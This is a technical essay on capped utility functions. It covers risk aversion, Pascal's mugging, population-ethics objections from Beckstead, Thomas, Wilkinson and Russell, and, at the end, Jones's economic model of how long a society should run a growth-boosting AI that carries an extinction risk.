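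*Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* (Arrow and Priebsch 2014) refers readers to *Bounding the CRRA Utility Functions* (Suen 2009) for the derivation. ("CRRA" stands for constant relative risk aversion.) For the upper condition, if relative risk aversion stays below some r less than 1 once wealth passes a level x, then beyond x marginal utility falls no faster than wealth raised to the power −r. The further gains in utility then add up to an infinite amount, so there can be no cap. If relative risk aversion instead stays above some r greater than 1, marginal utility falls fast enough that the further gains have a finite sum, at most x · u′(x)/(r − 1), so there must be a cap.

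If relative risk aversion tends to exactly 1 as wealth grows, the utility function may or may not have a cap. According to Suen's corollary, such a function has no cap, which is true of ln n but not of every case. For wealth n above 1, the function −1/ln n never exceeds 0, yet its relative risk aversion is 1 + 2/ln n, which tends to 1.

Arrow also hypothesised that people's absolute risk aversion falls as they get richer and that their relative risk aversion rises. According to the HET Website, the second part means that a person should become less willing to accept a risk when their wealth and the size of the risk grow together. For example, an investor with $100,000 might keep $40,000 of it in shares. On Arrow's hypothesis, if her wealth doubles, she will put more than $40,000 into shares but less than $80,000.

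Capped utility seems to support the hypothesis. If utility has both a cap and a minimum, and relative risk aversion approaches a limit at each end of the wealth range, then that limit must be at most 1 near zero wealth and at least 1 at very high wealth. Constant relative risk aversion meets both conditions only if it equals 1, but this gives logarithmic utility, which has no cap and no minimum.

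The main weakness of the inference is that the conditions concern only what happens as wealth approaches zero or infinity, not the range in which people actually live. Suen, who needed bounded utility to use standard methods in macroeconomics, shows how to construct a bounded utility function that has constant relative risk aversion except when consumption is very small or very large. So a cap is compatible with constant relative risk aversion at every level of wealth anyone has ever had. Likewise, finding that relative risk aversion rises among ordinary investors wouldn't establish that their utility has a cap, since their risk aversion might level off below 1.

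### Evidence from choices about money

The evidence on Arrow's hypothesis is mixed. *Risk Aversion Reversals* notes that Charles Holt and Susan Laury found increasing relative risk aversion in data they published in 2002 and modeled it with a utility function that has that property. *Relative risk aversion must be close to 1* (Levy, 2024) cites thirteen studies in support of constant relative risk aversion, six of them experimental. The thirteen include an analysis of panel data by Pierre-André Chiappori and Monica Paiella (2011).

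These findings may conflict less than they seem to. Levy defends constant relative risk aversion only for decisions involving a substantial part of a person's wealth, such as how to invest lifelong savings. For the smaller stakes typical of laboratory experiments, he says, many studies find that prospect theory or another behavioural model describes people's choices better. A rise in measured risk aversion between small and moderate laboratory prizes is therefore weak evidence about how risk aversion changes when someone's wealth doubles.

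Another argument for constant relative risk aversion comes from psychology. Sinn (1985), in *Psychophysical Laws in Risk Theory*, derives it from Weber's law, the principle that the smallest change a person can notice in a stimulus is a fixed proportion of the stimulus. If people perceive wealth this way, a 10% loss should feel similar to a rich person and a poor one. The argument depends on whether a law about perception also applies to preferences over wealth.

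Other work measures the level of relative risk aversion but doesn't establish how it changes with wealth. *Bounding risk aversion* (2026) finds that, for many experimental subjects, the data are consistent with an upper bound below 2. That bound allows both a constant value of 1 and a value that rises from 0.5 to 1.5 as wealth grows.

Levy thinks that if relative risk aversion is constant, its value must lie between 0.75 and 1.15, because any value outside that range implies choices almost nobody would make. He derives the lower limit from a gamble with a 1% chance of all the world's wealth, which he puts at $10^15, and a 99% chance of ending up with $1. Someone with a relative risk aversion below 0.75 would prefer this gamble to $10 million for certain, and someone with a value of 0.5 would give up as much as $100 billion for it.

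The upper limit comes from the opposite mistake. Someone with a relative risk aversion above 1.15 would rather have a total wealth of $1 for certain than an even chance of either one cent or all the wealth in the world. Levy relies on introspection because nobody could run the experiment with real payoffs. His two examples use ordinary sums at the bottom and a finite prize at the top, and they raise the same difficulties that positive and negative powers raise in the case of saving lives. If r is too low, the agent gives up a large certain good for a small chance of a much larger one, and if r is too high, it turns down an enormous prize to avoid a small chance of ending up near zero.

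## Does a higher cap or a differently shaped curve cure the refusal?

Mennen, commenting on *Against Expected Utility*, objected that Houshalter had set the cap too low and called bounded utility functions "a perfectly good general solution". Houshalter had chosen a cap of around 1,000 to keep the example manageable, and admitted that it could be much larger. In another reply, Houshalter was criticized for trying only "linearity, and a bound that's way too low".

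A higher cap raises the stake at which the refusal begins, but it also makes the agent more willing to give up a guaranteed life for a tiny chance of a huge prize. How much more willing depends on the shape of the curve.

### Raising the cap

Rescaling the utilities doesn't affect any choice, so a higher cap makes a difference only if it takes more lives to get close to it. For curves with a scale k, that means raising k.

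An agent with the exponential function refuses a 99% chance of doubling its stake when the stake is above k · ln 99, or about 4.6k. For it to accept at every stake up to 10 billion lives, which is more than the number of people now alive, k has to be about 2.2 billion.

The same k determines which long shots the agent takes. The agent won't give up x certain lives for any prize whose probability is below u(x)/U. When x is large, this threshold determines which likely gains the agent refuses. At x = 1, it is the smallest chance for which the agent would give up one certain life. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) likewise argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that a limit on how many times better a prize can be also limits how small a chance is worth taking.

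With k at 2.2 billion, u(1)/U is about 1 in 2.2 billion. The agent would give up saving one person for certain in return for a 1 in 2 billion chance of saving 6 billion. With k at 1,000, it would refuse any chance below about 1 in 1,000.

The other curves require different values of k, and so lead to different long shots.

| Utility function | k needed to accept a 99% chance of doubling at stakes up to 10 billion | Smallest chance for which the agent gives up one certain life |
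|---|---|---|
| Hard cap: n/k, at most 1 | 10.1 billion | 1 in 10.1 billion |
| tanh(n/k) | 3.8 billion | 1 in 3.8 billion |
| 1 − e^(−n/k) | 2.2 billion | 1 in 2.2 billion |
| (2/π) · arctan(πn/2k) | 489 million | 1 in 489 million |
| n/(n + k) | 204 million | 1 in 204 million |

Whether these chances are too small to bother with is a matter of judgement, but they are far larger than the mugger's. At Bostrom's odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion, the agent with the exponential function would keep its one certain life unless k were at least about 10 quadrillion. So with any k between 2.2 billion and 10 quadrillion, the agent would accept a 99% chance of doubling any stake up to 10 billion lives and still refuse that mugger.

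This range partly answers a dilemma that a commenter raised under *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*. The commenter wrote that if the cap is a practical figure, it looks like insensitivity to the number of people affected, and if it is astronomically high, in practice it is the same as having no cap. Blair replied that the cap was very far up, above Blair's own hopes for humanity but not wildly so. A participant in the online discussion *how do bounded utility functions work if you are uncertain* similarly said that if the welfare of everyone in Ancient Egypt counts for 1 unit of utility, the cap could still be more than 10^100. But a cap that high doesn't help with Bostrom's odds, so the commenter's worry is justified for caps of that size.

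A high cap can also leave the St Petersburg problem largely in place. Shapley (1976) argued in *Lotteries and Menus* that the game can be modified so that its utilities are bounded but valuing money in proportion to its amount still looks just as absurd. Suppose, for example, that an agent's utility equals n, the number of people saved, up to a hard cap at 10 billion. Someone tosses a coin up to 16 times, and if the first heads comes on toss t, 4^t people are saved. The largest prize is about 4.3 billion lives, well below the cap, and the expected number saved is 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 65,536 = 131,070. The agent would therefore give up saving 131,000 people for certain in order to play, although there is a 97% chance that the game saves no more than 1,024.

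### The limit on doublings

In the table, the curves that approach their caps more slowly do better because they let the agent accept the same doublings without chasing such small chances. A limit on this improvement applies to every curve.

Imagine that an agent can save one person for certain, and that it would accept a chance p of doubling this to two, the same chance of doubling two to four, and so on. To accept at a stake of n, it needs p · u(2n) to be at least u(n), so each doubling has to multiply its utility by at least 1/p. After m doublings,

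u(2^m) ≥ u(1)/p^m.

Utility never exceeds U, so u(1)/U can be at most p^m.

Now add the condition that the agent never gives up one certain life for a chance smaller than q, however large the prize. This requires u(1)/U to be at least q. Both conditions can hold only if q ≤ p^m, and taking logarithms gives

m ≤ ln(1/q)/ln(1/p).

If q is one in a million, utility can increase at most a millionfold between the first life and the cap, whatever the shape of the curve. A doubling that the agent accepts at a 60% chance of success must multiply utility by at least 1.67, while one that it accepts only at 99% need multiply it by no more than 1.01.

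| Chance at which the agent accepts each doubling | Most doublings, if q is 1 in a million | Lives after the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,374 | about 4 × 10^413 |
| 90% | 131 | about 3 × 10^39 |
| 75% | 48 | 281 trillion |
| 60% | 27 | 134 million |
| 50% | 19 | 524,288 |

If we want the agent to ignore more long shots, the limit tightens quickly. Raising q from one in a million to one in 1,000 cuts the number of doublings at 60% from 27 to 13, and 13 doublings take the agent from one life to only 8,192.

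### What it costs to accept 99% everywhere

Houshalter's example only requires the agent to accept a 99% chance of doubling. The table shows that an agent can do this up to a number of lives far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and still never give up a guaranteed life for a chance below one in a million.

However, the curve has to be extremely flat from the first life onwards. One suitable function is u(n) = n^0.0145, which reaches a cap of 1 million at about 6 × 10^413 lives. (Replacing the corner with an asymptote would lower this limit a little.) Each doubling of lives multiplies utility by just over 1.0101, so the agent only just accepts a 99% chance of doubling.

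The agent accepts a bet at even odds only if the prize has at least twice the utility of the stake. With this function, a prize a billion times the size of the stake has only about 1.35 times the utility. The agent would therefore rather save one person for certain than take a 50% chance of saving a billion, and would rather save 1,000 for certain than take a 50% chance of saving a trillion. It would accept a coin toss only for a prize about 6 × 10^20 times its stake. The function removes one refusal but produces another, which starts at a single life and which many people would find worse.

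Beckstead and Thomas use a coin toss to argue that capped utility leads to implausible caution even when no probability is close to 0 or 1. Suppose that 10^10 extra years of happy life would take you extremely close to the cap. Option A gives you those years if a fair coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. Option B gives you 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The additional happy years add almost nothing to your utility. If the extra second of misery takes away more than they add, A has the higher expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas reach similar conclusions about several theories that don't use expected utility.

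A defender of caps could reply that the value of 10^10 years should not be so close to the cap. That would resolve this example, but the same problem arises with larger numbers, because under any cap, some number of years is almost as good as any greater number.

For a limited range of stakes, however, an agent can do much better than either the exponential function or n^0.0145. Take u(n) = n^0.6, with a cap of 1 million, which it reaches at exactly 10 billion lives. An agent with this function:

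- accepts a 66% chance of doubling at any stake up to 5 billion lives;
- accepts a 99% chance of doubling up to about 9.8 billion;
- never gives up one certain life for a chance below one in a million.

This agent takes an even chance of a prize if the prize is more than about 3.2 times its stake. It refuses a 60% chance of saving two million people when it could save one million for certain, so anyone who thinks the gamble is clearly better will still object. But its caution is mild compared with refusing a 99% chance, and its threshold for long shots is over two thousand times higher than that of the exponential function with k at 2.2 billion.

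Anyone who thinks one in a million is still too small a chance to act on can use n^0.3 with a cap of 1,000, which raises the threshold to one in 1,000 and also reaches its cap at 10 billion lives. The agent then needs about an 81% chance of success to accept a doubling, and at even odds it needs a prize ten times its stake.

The agent can be more cautious at some stakes than at others. Suppose it accepts a 51% chance of doubling until it reaches 1,024 lives. Those ten doublings use up a factor of about 840 of the millionfold increase in its utility. The rest is enough for another 67 doublings at 90%, which take it to about 1.5 × 10^23 lives. But if its utility grows by the same factor with each of these 67 doublings, it needs a prize about 96 times its stake to accept an even chance above 1,024 lives.

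Mennen's reply therefore works for any fixed range of stakes, provided that we choose the shape of the curve as well as the height of the cap. It isn't a general solution. With the curve n^0.6, an agent that can save 9.9 billion people for certain refuses a 99% chance of saving any larger number, and a higher cap only increases the number at which this happens.

### Caps that move with the stakes

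Any fixed cap eventually leads to the refusal, so one response is to let the cap rise with the stakes. A commenter under *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* raised another worry about caps, predicting that someone close to their maximum utility would care less and less about each new thing, and called this "utility death". A cap that always stayed well above the agent's current utility would prevent this.

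One option is to keep the exponential function but set k, in each decision, equal to the largest prize on offer. In a choice between n certain lives and a chance of 2n, k is 2n, and the agent accepts the gamble whenever the chance of success is above about 62%, whatever the stake. But the agent also accepts the mugger's offer if the prize is large enough. As the mugger names larger prizes, k grows with them, and the utility of one certain life becomes a smaller fraction of the maximum. At Bostrom's odds, the agent gives up the life once the prize is above about 16 quadrillion lives.

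Setting k to the smallest nonzero number of lives on offer seems to work better. If the agent can either save n people for certain or gamble on saving more, k equals n, and the certain option always has 63.2% of the maximum utility. The agent will gamble on saving twice as many people if the chance of success is above about 73%, however many lives are at stake. It refuses any gamble with a chance of success below 63.2%, however large the prize. It accepts Houshalter's gamble at every scale and refuses every mugger.

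But its choices are inconsistent. Suppose the agent starts with an option that saves 1,000 people for certain, and someone offers it four exchanges, one after another.

| What the agent has | What it is offered | k | Expected utility of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lives for certain | 80% chance of 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.632 against 0.692 |
| 80% chance of 2,000 | 64% chance of 4,000 | 2,000 | 0.506 against 0.553 |
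| 64% chance of 4,000 | 51.2% chance of 8,000 | 4,000 | 0.405 against 0.443 |
| 51.2% chance of 8,000 | 1 life for certain | 1 | 0.512 against 0.632 |

The agent prefers what it is offered each time, so it makes all four exchanges. It starts out able to save 1,000 people for certain and ends up able to save one, though no outcome has changed in value. It accepts the final offer because a single life is now the smallest number on offer, so k falls to 1 and 8,000 lives have hardly more utility than ten.

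An agent with a single fixed utility function cannot end up in this position. It assigns each option one expected utility, whatever it compares the option with. Four exchanges that each raise expected utility must therefore leave the agent with a higher expected utility than it started with, and one certain life can never have more utility than 1,000 certain lives.

The discussion *how do bounded utility functions work if you are uncertain* raises a worry about a similar cycle involving lottery tickets. An agent with a capped utility function won't pay a dollar for a tiny chance of an enormous prize, but it will pay a penny for the same chance of a prize one hundredth the size. If it ignores the tickets it already has when judging each purchase, it buys 100 penny tickets. Together they amount to the dollar ticket it didn't want, so it exchanges them for a dollar and is back where it began.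 With a small fee on each round, it would steadily lose money.

Others in the discussion traced the problem to the fresh start, in which the agent subtracted the prizes it already had and then applied the capped function to the difference. If it instead applies the capped function to each complete outcome and then subtracts the utilities, it chooses exactly as an ordinary expected utility maximiser does. Such an agent stops buying penny tickets before it has 100, because the changes in expected utility from the 100 purchases add up to the change from buying the dollar ticket. If the dollar ticket is a bad deal, at least one of the penny tickets must be too.

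### Counting the share of achievable good

Some participants in forum discussions of capped utility propose adding a term for the proportion of the achievable good that the agent brings about. Whether this leads to cycles depends on what "achievable" means. If it means the most the agent could achieve in the current decision, the term changes between decisions, so the agent is again using a different utility function each time. If it means a fixed total that is the same for every decision, the term is part of a single utility function and the agent's choices are consistent.

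Suppose the most anyone could ever save is 10 billion people. We can give half the weight to the exponential function with k = 1,000 and half to the share of the 10 billion:

u(n) = ½ · (1 − e^(−n/1,000)) + ½ · n/10,000,000,000.

When it can save one life for certain, the agent rejects any gamble with less than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. With a billion lives at stake, it accepts a 99% chance of doubling them, because the second billion adds another 5% of the maximum utility. But it refuses the same gamble when between about 4,600 and 102 million lives are at stake. In that range, the exponential term is already close to its maximum, and the stake is too small a share of 10 billion for doubling it to add much. The share term has moved the refusal to the middle of the range, where many real disasters would fall.

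The agent may also be unsure how much good is achievable. It can still be consistent if its utility function gives a fixed score to each combination of lives saved and lives it could have saved, but its choices may be strange. Suppose it cares only about the fraction it saves of the lives that could be saved, and thinks it equally likely that the most anyone could save is 1,000 people or 10 billion. Plan A saves all 1,000 if the smaller figure is correct, and nobody otherwise. Plan B saves 9 billion if the larger figure is correct, and nobody otherwise. Plan A has an expected utility of 0.5 and Plan B 0.45, so the agent chooses a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people over a 50% chance of saving 9 billion.

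## Should lives the agent cannot affect change the risk it accepts?

The calculations so far have included only the people an agent could save. But many people think a good life matters wherever and whenever someone lives it. An agent with this view applies its utility function to the total number of good lives in the world, including those in ancient Egypt and in galaxies it will never reach. If the function has a cap, the agent's distance from the cap depends on how many such lives there have been. So it seems that the agent should find out how many good lives there were in ancient Egypt before deciding whether to gamble on a rescue.

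The objection comes from population ethics, where it was used against views such as the one that we should maximise average well-being. On that view, whether to have a child depends on whether the child would raise or lower the average across all of history, which depends in part on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Beckstead and Thomas, and also Wilkinson, raise similar objections to theories that refuse long shots, including expected utility theory with a capped utility function.

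### How a known background changes the gamble

Let b be the background, meaning the number of good lives that exist whatever the agent does. If a gamble fails, the agent now gets u(b) instead of 0. It will risk a stake n for a prize N when the chance of success is above

[u(b + n) − u(b)] / [u(b + N) − u(b)].

The risk an agent accepts depends on the ratio between the differences in utility at stake, not on their absolute size. An agent very close to its cap can add hardly any utility by saving people, but it still prefers a tiny gain to none. If the lives it cannot affect shrink every difference in utility by the same proportion, the agent chooses exactly as it did before. On most curves, however, the differences shrink by different proportions, so the agent's choices can change.

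For u(n) = n/(n + k), some algebra gives

u(b + n) − u(b) = k/(k + b) · n/(n + k + b).

The first factor is the same for every n, so it doesn't affect choices. The second is the original function with k + b in place of k. A background of b lives therefore has the same effect as adding b to the scale.

With k = 1,000 and no background lives, the agent prefers saving 60,000 people for certain to a 99% chance of saving 120,000. With a background of 1,000 lives, it accepts the gamble because failure leaves it with half the maximum utility instead of none. The gamble's expected utility is then 0.9869, compared with 0.9839 for the certain option. A background of only 225 lives is enough to change its choice, so the discovery of one more Egyptian village could change whether it takes the gamble.

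| Background, with u(n) = n/(n + 1,000) | Stake above which the agent refuses a 99% chance of doubling | Smallest chance for which it gives up one certain life |
|---|---|---|
| none | 49,000 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 9,000 | 490,000 | 1 in 10,001 |
| 1 million | 49 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 100 billion | 4.9 trillion | 1 in 100 billion |

An agent that counts all of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would accept a 99% chance of doubling any stake it could face on Earth, but it would also accept bets with a much lower chance of winning. If distant galaxies contain more than about 10 quadrillion good lives, the cap would not stop the agent from accepting even an offer at the odds of Bostrom's mugger, provided the prize is large enough.

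Other curves respond differently. With tanh(n/k) and k = 1,000, a large background makes the agent slightly more cautious, so it starts refusing to double at a stake of about 2,298 lives instead of 2,644. With a hard cap at 1,000, a background of 1,000 lives leaves the agent indifferent between saving everyone and saving nobody.

### The exponential curve

For u(n) = 1 − e^(−n/k), adding a background gives

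u(b + n) = e^(−b/k) · u(n) + (1 − e^(−b/k)).

Adding the background lives multiplies the agent's utility by a positive number and adds a constant, so the agent ranks gambles as before. With k = 1,000 and a background of 10,000 lives, every difference in utility becomes about 22,000 times smaller, but the agent still starts refusing a 99% chance of doubling once 4,595 lives are at stake.

No other smooth capped function has this property. If adding b to every outcome never changes a choice, then absolute risk aversion, −u″(n)/u′(n), must be the same at n and at b + n for every b, so it must equal a constant r. The slope of u is then proportional to e^(−rn). If r is zero, u is a straight line, and if r is negative, u climbs ever more steeply. Only a positive r gives a cap, and the result is the exponential function with k = 1/r. An agent with this function still changes its choices under outcome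 scaling. Only an agent with a straight-line utility function makes the same choices regardless of both scale and background.

The agent need not know how large the background is. Let B be the uncertain background and X the number of people it saves, and suppose that B and X are independent, meaning that learning one would tell it nothing about the other. Writing E for an expected value, its expected utility is

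1 − E[e^(−B/k)] · E[e^(−X/k)].

The first expected value is the same positive number for every option, so the ranking depends only on X. The exponential agent can therefore decide without knowing anything about ancient Egypt, and the simple form of the objection does not apply to it.

This holds as long as the agent is choosing only between ways of saving lives. If it also values something else, such as its own comfort, and adds that value separately, the number of background lives affects how much comfort it will give up to save someone. With 10,000 background lives and k = 1,000, it would give up only about 1/22,000 as much as it would with none. Beckstead and Thomas similarly find it implausible that greatly improving hundreds of millions of lives in extreme poverty could have only trivial value because many great things happened in remote galaxies long ago.

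### When the background and the gamble are linked

The independence assumption is essential. Beckstead and Thomas describe three prospects in which the same event determines both how many people live in a distant galaxy and whether the agent's plan works. The table gives numbers for their example. Whatever the agent does, there is a 50% chance that 5,000 people live in the other galaxy.

| Total number of lives | Probability 50% | Probability 0.4% | Probability 49.6% |
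|---|---|---|---|
| A: do nothing | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| C | 5,000 + N | 0 | 0 |

Compared with doing nothing, B offers a 0.4% chance of 5,000 more lives, while C offers a 50% chance of N more. The exponential agent with k = 1,000 prefers B however large N is, even though C seems far better when N is large. B adds 0.00397 to the agent's expected utility, while C can add at most 0.00337, because C helps only when the 5,000 distant people have already brought the total within 0.7% of the cap.

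If a separate coin toss decided whether the distant people existed, the agent would choose C. The probabilities in the agent's own plans would not change, and neither would the probability that the distant people exist.

One could defend B as insurance, since it helps in a case where there would otherwise be nobody. A preference for insurance is reasonable up to a point, and Beckstead and Thomas allow that modest sensitivity to unaffected lives may be acceptable. They object to how extreme this sensitivity becomes. They argue that every timid theory has a case in which C is no better than B, even though C offers a trillion times as many extra lives with more than a trillion times the probability. For the exponential agent with k = 1,000, a distant population of 28,000 is enough to produce such a case. The agent would rather have a 1 in 2 trillion chance of creating 28,000 lives than a 50%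 chance of creating any number.

In a second case, called "Lingering doubt", the society is a utopia whose historians describe an equally happy past. The historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that earlier generations hid a much worse history. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the accepted history is true. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

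A capped agent could choose the second policy. Let k be 1 billion lives, and suppose there have been 20 billion good lives if the accepted history is true but only 1 billion if it is false, which has a one in a million chance. The first policy adds the equivalent of a billion good lives if the history is true, and the second adds the equivalent of 10 million if it is false. The first raises expected utility by about 1.3 billionths and the second by about 3.7 billionths, so the agent chooses the second. It does so even though the second policy is almost certain to help nobody and has an expected benefit equivalent to 10 lives, compared with nearly a billion for the first.

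In a variant that circulates online, Pascal's mugger tells someone who remembers an immensely long and happy life that the memories are false, and offers to extend their real, much shorter life for five dollars. Suppose the person has an exponential utility function for years of happiness and remembers 40 times k years. If the memories are real, everything they could still lose is worth at most e^(−40) of the maximum, or about 4 in a billion billion. Even if they think the chance that the mugger is telling the truth is only 1 in 10 quadrillion, a long enough extension has a higher expected value than that, so they pay. The cap limits how much the mugger can offer, but it also makes what the person would give up almost worthless.

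### Wilkinson's argument from an uncertain past

Background Independence, a principle in Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism*, holds that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it remains so when we add the same fixed value to every outcome of both. Wilkinson says that expected utility theory violates this principle when the utility function is concave or bounded. The exponential function is an exception, since it is concave and capped but satisfies the principle. However, it has no minimum if value can fall without limit, and no function bounded both above and below is an exception.

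Wilkinson then argues that satisfying Background Independence isn't enough. Suppose a theory says that a value v for certain is at least as good as a tiny probability ε of any larger value V. Add an independent background that might be enormously good or bad, with probabilities that fall off very slowly toward the extremes, as in a Cauchy distribution. The certain v raises the total to a given level only if the background falls short of that level by v or less. The long shot, if it succeeds, can make up a shortfall as large as V. If the background is uncertain enough and V is large enough, the long shot is at least as likely as the certain v to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some.

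Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance, and almost all of them accept that the dominant option is better. So the agent must now prefer the long shot, although it didn't without the background. With a Cauchy background, the uncertainty has to be roughly as large as v/ε. For one certain life and a one-in-a-million chance, that is about a million lives.

The exponential agent avoids this if the background is a number of lives, because that number can't fall below zero. With Wilkinson's background, which might be arbitrarily bad, E[e^(−B/k)] is infinite, so both options have an expected utility of minus infinity and the agent needs another rule to choose between them. If it adopts stochastic dominance, its choice depends on its uncertainty about the past after all.

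In the last step, Wilkinson imagines that the uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley and that the agent could resolve it through years of research. By Background Independence, the agent knows that whatever it discovers, it will judge the long shot no better than the certain good. Yet until it does the research, stochastic dominance requires it to judge the long shot better. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

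### Russell's answer

*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) argues that this last step rests on Negative Reflection, the principle that if one option isn't better than another given any possible answer to a question, then it isn't better before we know the answer. Negative Reflection seems hard to deny, but Russell proves that it and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is false. Wilkinson's premises include both, so they contradict one another.

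The proof uses the St Petersburg game. If fanaticism is true, we can choose prizes that make a game better than every one of its own outcomes. If we take two independent games of this kind and make the prizes in the second slightly better, then the second game is better than the first by stochastic dominance. But once we learn the second game's outcome, we have an ordinary finite prize, and the first game is better than any such prize. Negative Reflection then implies that the second game is not better than the first, which is a contradiction.

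Russell has a similar reply to the three prospects A, B and C. The natural principle behind that argument is Separability, which says that adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes which is better. Suppose that only the number of lives matters, and let W be a game that creates 2, 4, 8 and so on lives with probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Games X and Y also depend on a separate coin toss. X creates one life on heads and one fewer than twice W's result on tails, while Y does the reverse. Each has the same probabilities as W but one life fewer in every outcome, so W is better than either. By Separability, two copies of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, are better than X here and Y there. But X and Y together always create twice as many lives as W, the same number as the two copies, so the two pairs should be equally good.

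So Separability and stochastic dominance can't both be true if only numbers matter. Russell concludes that our intuitions about distant lives are less trustworthy than they seem. That weakens the case against the capped agent but doesn't remove it, because A, B and C require only a version of Separability restricted to prospects with finitely many outcomes, and that version is consistent with stochastic dominance. Russell thinks the restricted version might be true, but he doubts that anything supports it without also supporting the full version. Wilkinson (2023) argues in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that the premises of the Egyptology argument can be defended against Russell's objections.

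Russell also describes a way to keep both Separability and a cap. The agent has one capped utility function for what happens nearby and another for what happens far away, and adds the two utilities. Distant lives add the same amount to every option, even when the same event affects both places, so the agent chooses C over B if N is large. The drawback is that it matters where people live. If both functions are exponential with k = 1,000, the agent prefers 500 people here and 500 there (total utility 0.787) to 1,500 people here (0.777). The agent also still refuses a 99% chance of doubling a large stake in its own galaxy.

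### Counting only the difference one makes

A simpler repair is to leave out the background. For each way the world might be, the agent works out how many more people there would be if it acted than if it did nothing, and applies its capped function to that number. It then chooses C over B, chooses the first policy in "Lingering doubt", and has no reason to study Egypt.

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, object that someone who is risk-averse about the difference they make can prefer a prospect that is worse for the world. The example below is one of theirs, a coin toss, with larger numbers.

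| Total number of lives | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 0 |
| Plan D | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Plan E | 1,000 | 2,000 + x |

Plan D makes a difference of 1,000 lives either way, which has a utility of 0.632 on the exponential curve with k = 1,000. Plan E makes no difference on heads, so its expected utility is at most 0.5, and the agent chooses D. But D gives the world an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000 lives, while E gives it an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000 + x. E stochastically dominates D, and the agent rejects it even if x is a billion.

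The problem gets worse when several agents act. In another of their examples, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe rescue and a risky one, and exactly one of the risky rescues would succeed. Suppose each safe rescue saves 700 people and a successful risky one saves 4,000. With the same curve, each agent prefers the safe rescue, because its expected utility is 0.503 and the risky rescue's is 0.491. Together they save 1,400 people, but they would have been certain to save 4,000 if both had chosen the risky rescue.

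Greaves and colleagues conclude that such preferences can't be purely benevolent. They don't call the preferences immoral, and they consider whether a desire for a meaningful life might justify them. They also point out that an agent can avoid these results by maximising the expected difference it makes. But if the agent counts that difference in lives, it has no cap and is vulnerable to the mugger. If it applies a capped function to the totals and then takes the difference, it is maximising ordinary expected utility with the background lives included.

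*Better difference-making views*, a forum post, suggests several changes, including sorting outcomes so that it no longer matters which ones occur together. In a simple version, the agent ranks the possible totals from worst to best, both for acting and for doing nothing, and subtracts the second list from the first. It then chooses plan E. But its choices again depend on its uncertainty about the background. Suppose it can save 900 people for certain or take an even chance of saving 4,000. With no background, it saves the 900, which has an expected utility of 0.593 against 0.491 for the gamble. Now suppose there is an even chance, independent of the gamble, that 1,000 people once lived in a remote valley, and otherwise nobody did. The sorted differences for the gamble become 0, 1,000, 3,000 and 4,000, each with a probability of one quarter. The gamble's expected utility rises to 0.641, so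 the agent takes it.

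## What do capped utilities imply in published models of catastrophic risk?

The examples so far used an arbitrary number of lives for k, so they didn't show how close a real decision-maker is to the cap. Two economic models of advanced AI require an estimate of this, because they compare what people already have with a large gain that comes with a chance of human extinction. The estimate is based on the value people place on avoiding death in one model, and on research into how people value extra years of life in the other.

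### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. The figures here are from the working paper, not the 2024 journal version. In his first model, each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. The growth rate is about five times the US average over the past 150 years, and Jones says he made up the 1%. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and if people survive, their consumption stays constant forever.

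His utility function has constant relative risk aversion, γ:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln c when γ = 1.

Here c is consumption per person, with today's American average set to 1, and ū is a constant. If γ is above 1, the second term is a negative power of c, so utility has a cap of ū. A negative power would normally mean refusing any gamble with a chance of ending up with nothing, but Jones avoids this by treating death as a separate outcome with a utility of 0.

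To measure how much better present life is than death, he uses the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people will pay to reduce small risks of dying. A value of about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left comes to $250,000 a year, or roughly six times the average American's annual consumption of $40,000. This gives present life a utility of 6. The cap is then 7 if γ is 2, and 6.5 if γ is 3.

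If another year of AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of losing everything, the year is worth running as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption. With log utility, the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 10 years' consumption only when consumption has grown 55-fold. With γ = 2, growth of 57% is enough.

| Relative risk aversion γ | Cap | Increase in consumption before stopping | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
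|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | none | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society shouldn't use the AI at all on any of these curves, because a year of life is already worth six years' consumption and the ratio of growth to risk is only 5. So the gamble isn't always worth taking under log utility, but the decision is very sensitive to the yearly risk, which nobody knows.

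The percentages in the table are the risks at which society would stop if it could do so at any time. They are lower than the risks society would accept for a fixed prize. If the only choice were between today's consumption and a single gamble on 55 times as much, society would accept a risk of up to 40% with log utility and about 14% with γ = 2.

### What infinite consumption is worth

With γ = 2, the largest acceptable risk, 1 − u(n)/U, is 1 − 6/7, or about 14%, and raising the prize from 55 times today's consumption to infinity makes almost no difference to it. With γ = 3, the largest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/6.5, or about 8%. Both percentages are calculated from Jones's calibration, but he does not report them.

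His own figures for infinite consumption are about half and a third as large, at 7.1% and 2.6%. They come from a second model, in which society decides once whether to adopt the AI and any extinction happens immediately. They are smaller because people who reject the AI in this model still get richer, by 2% a year.

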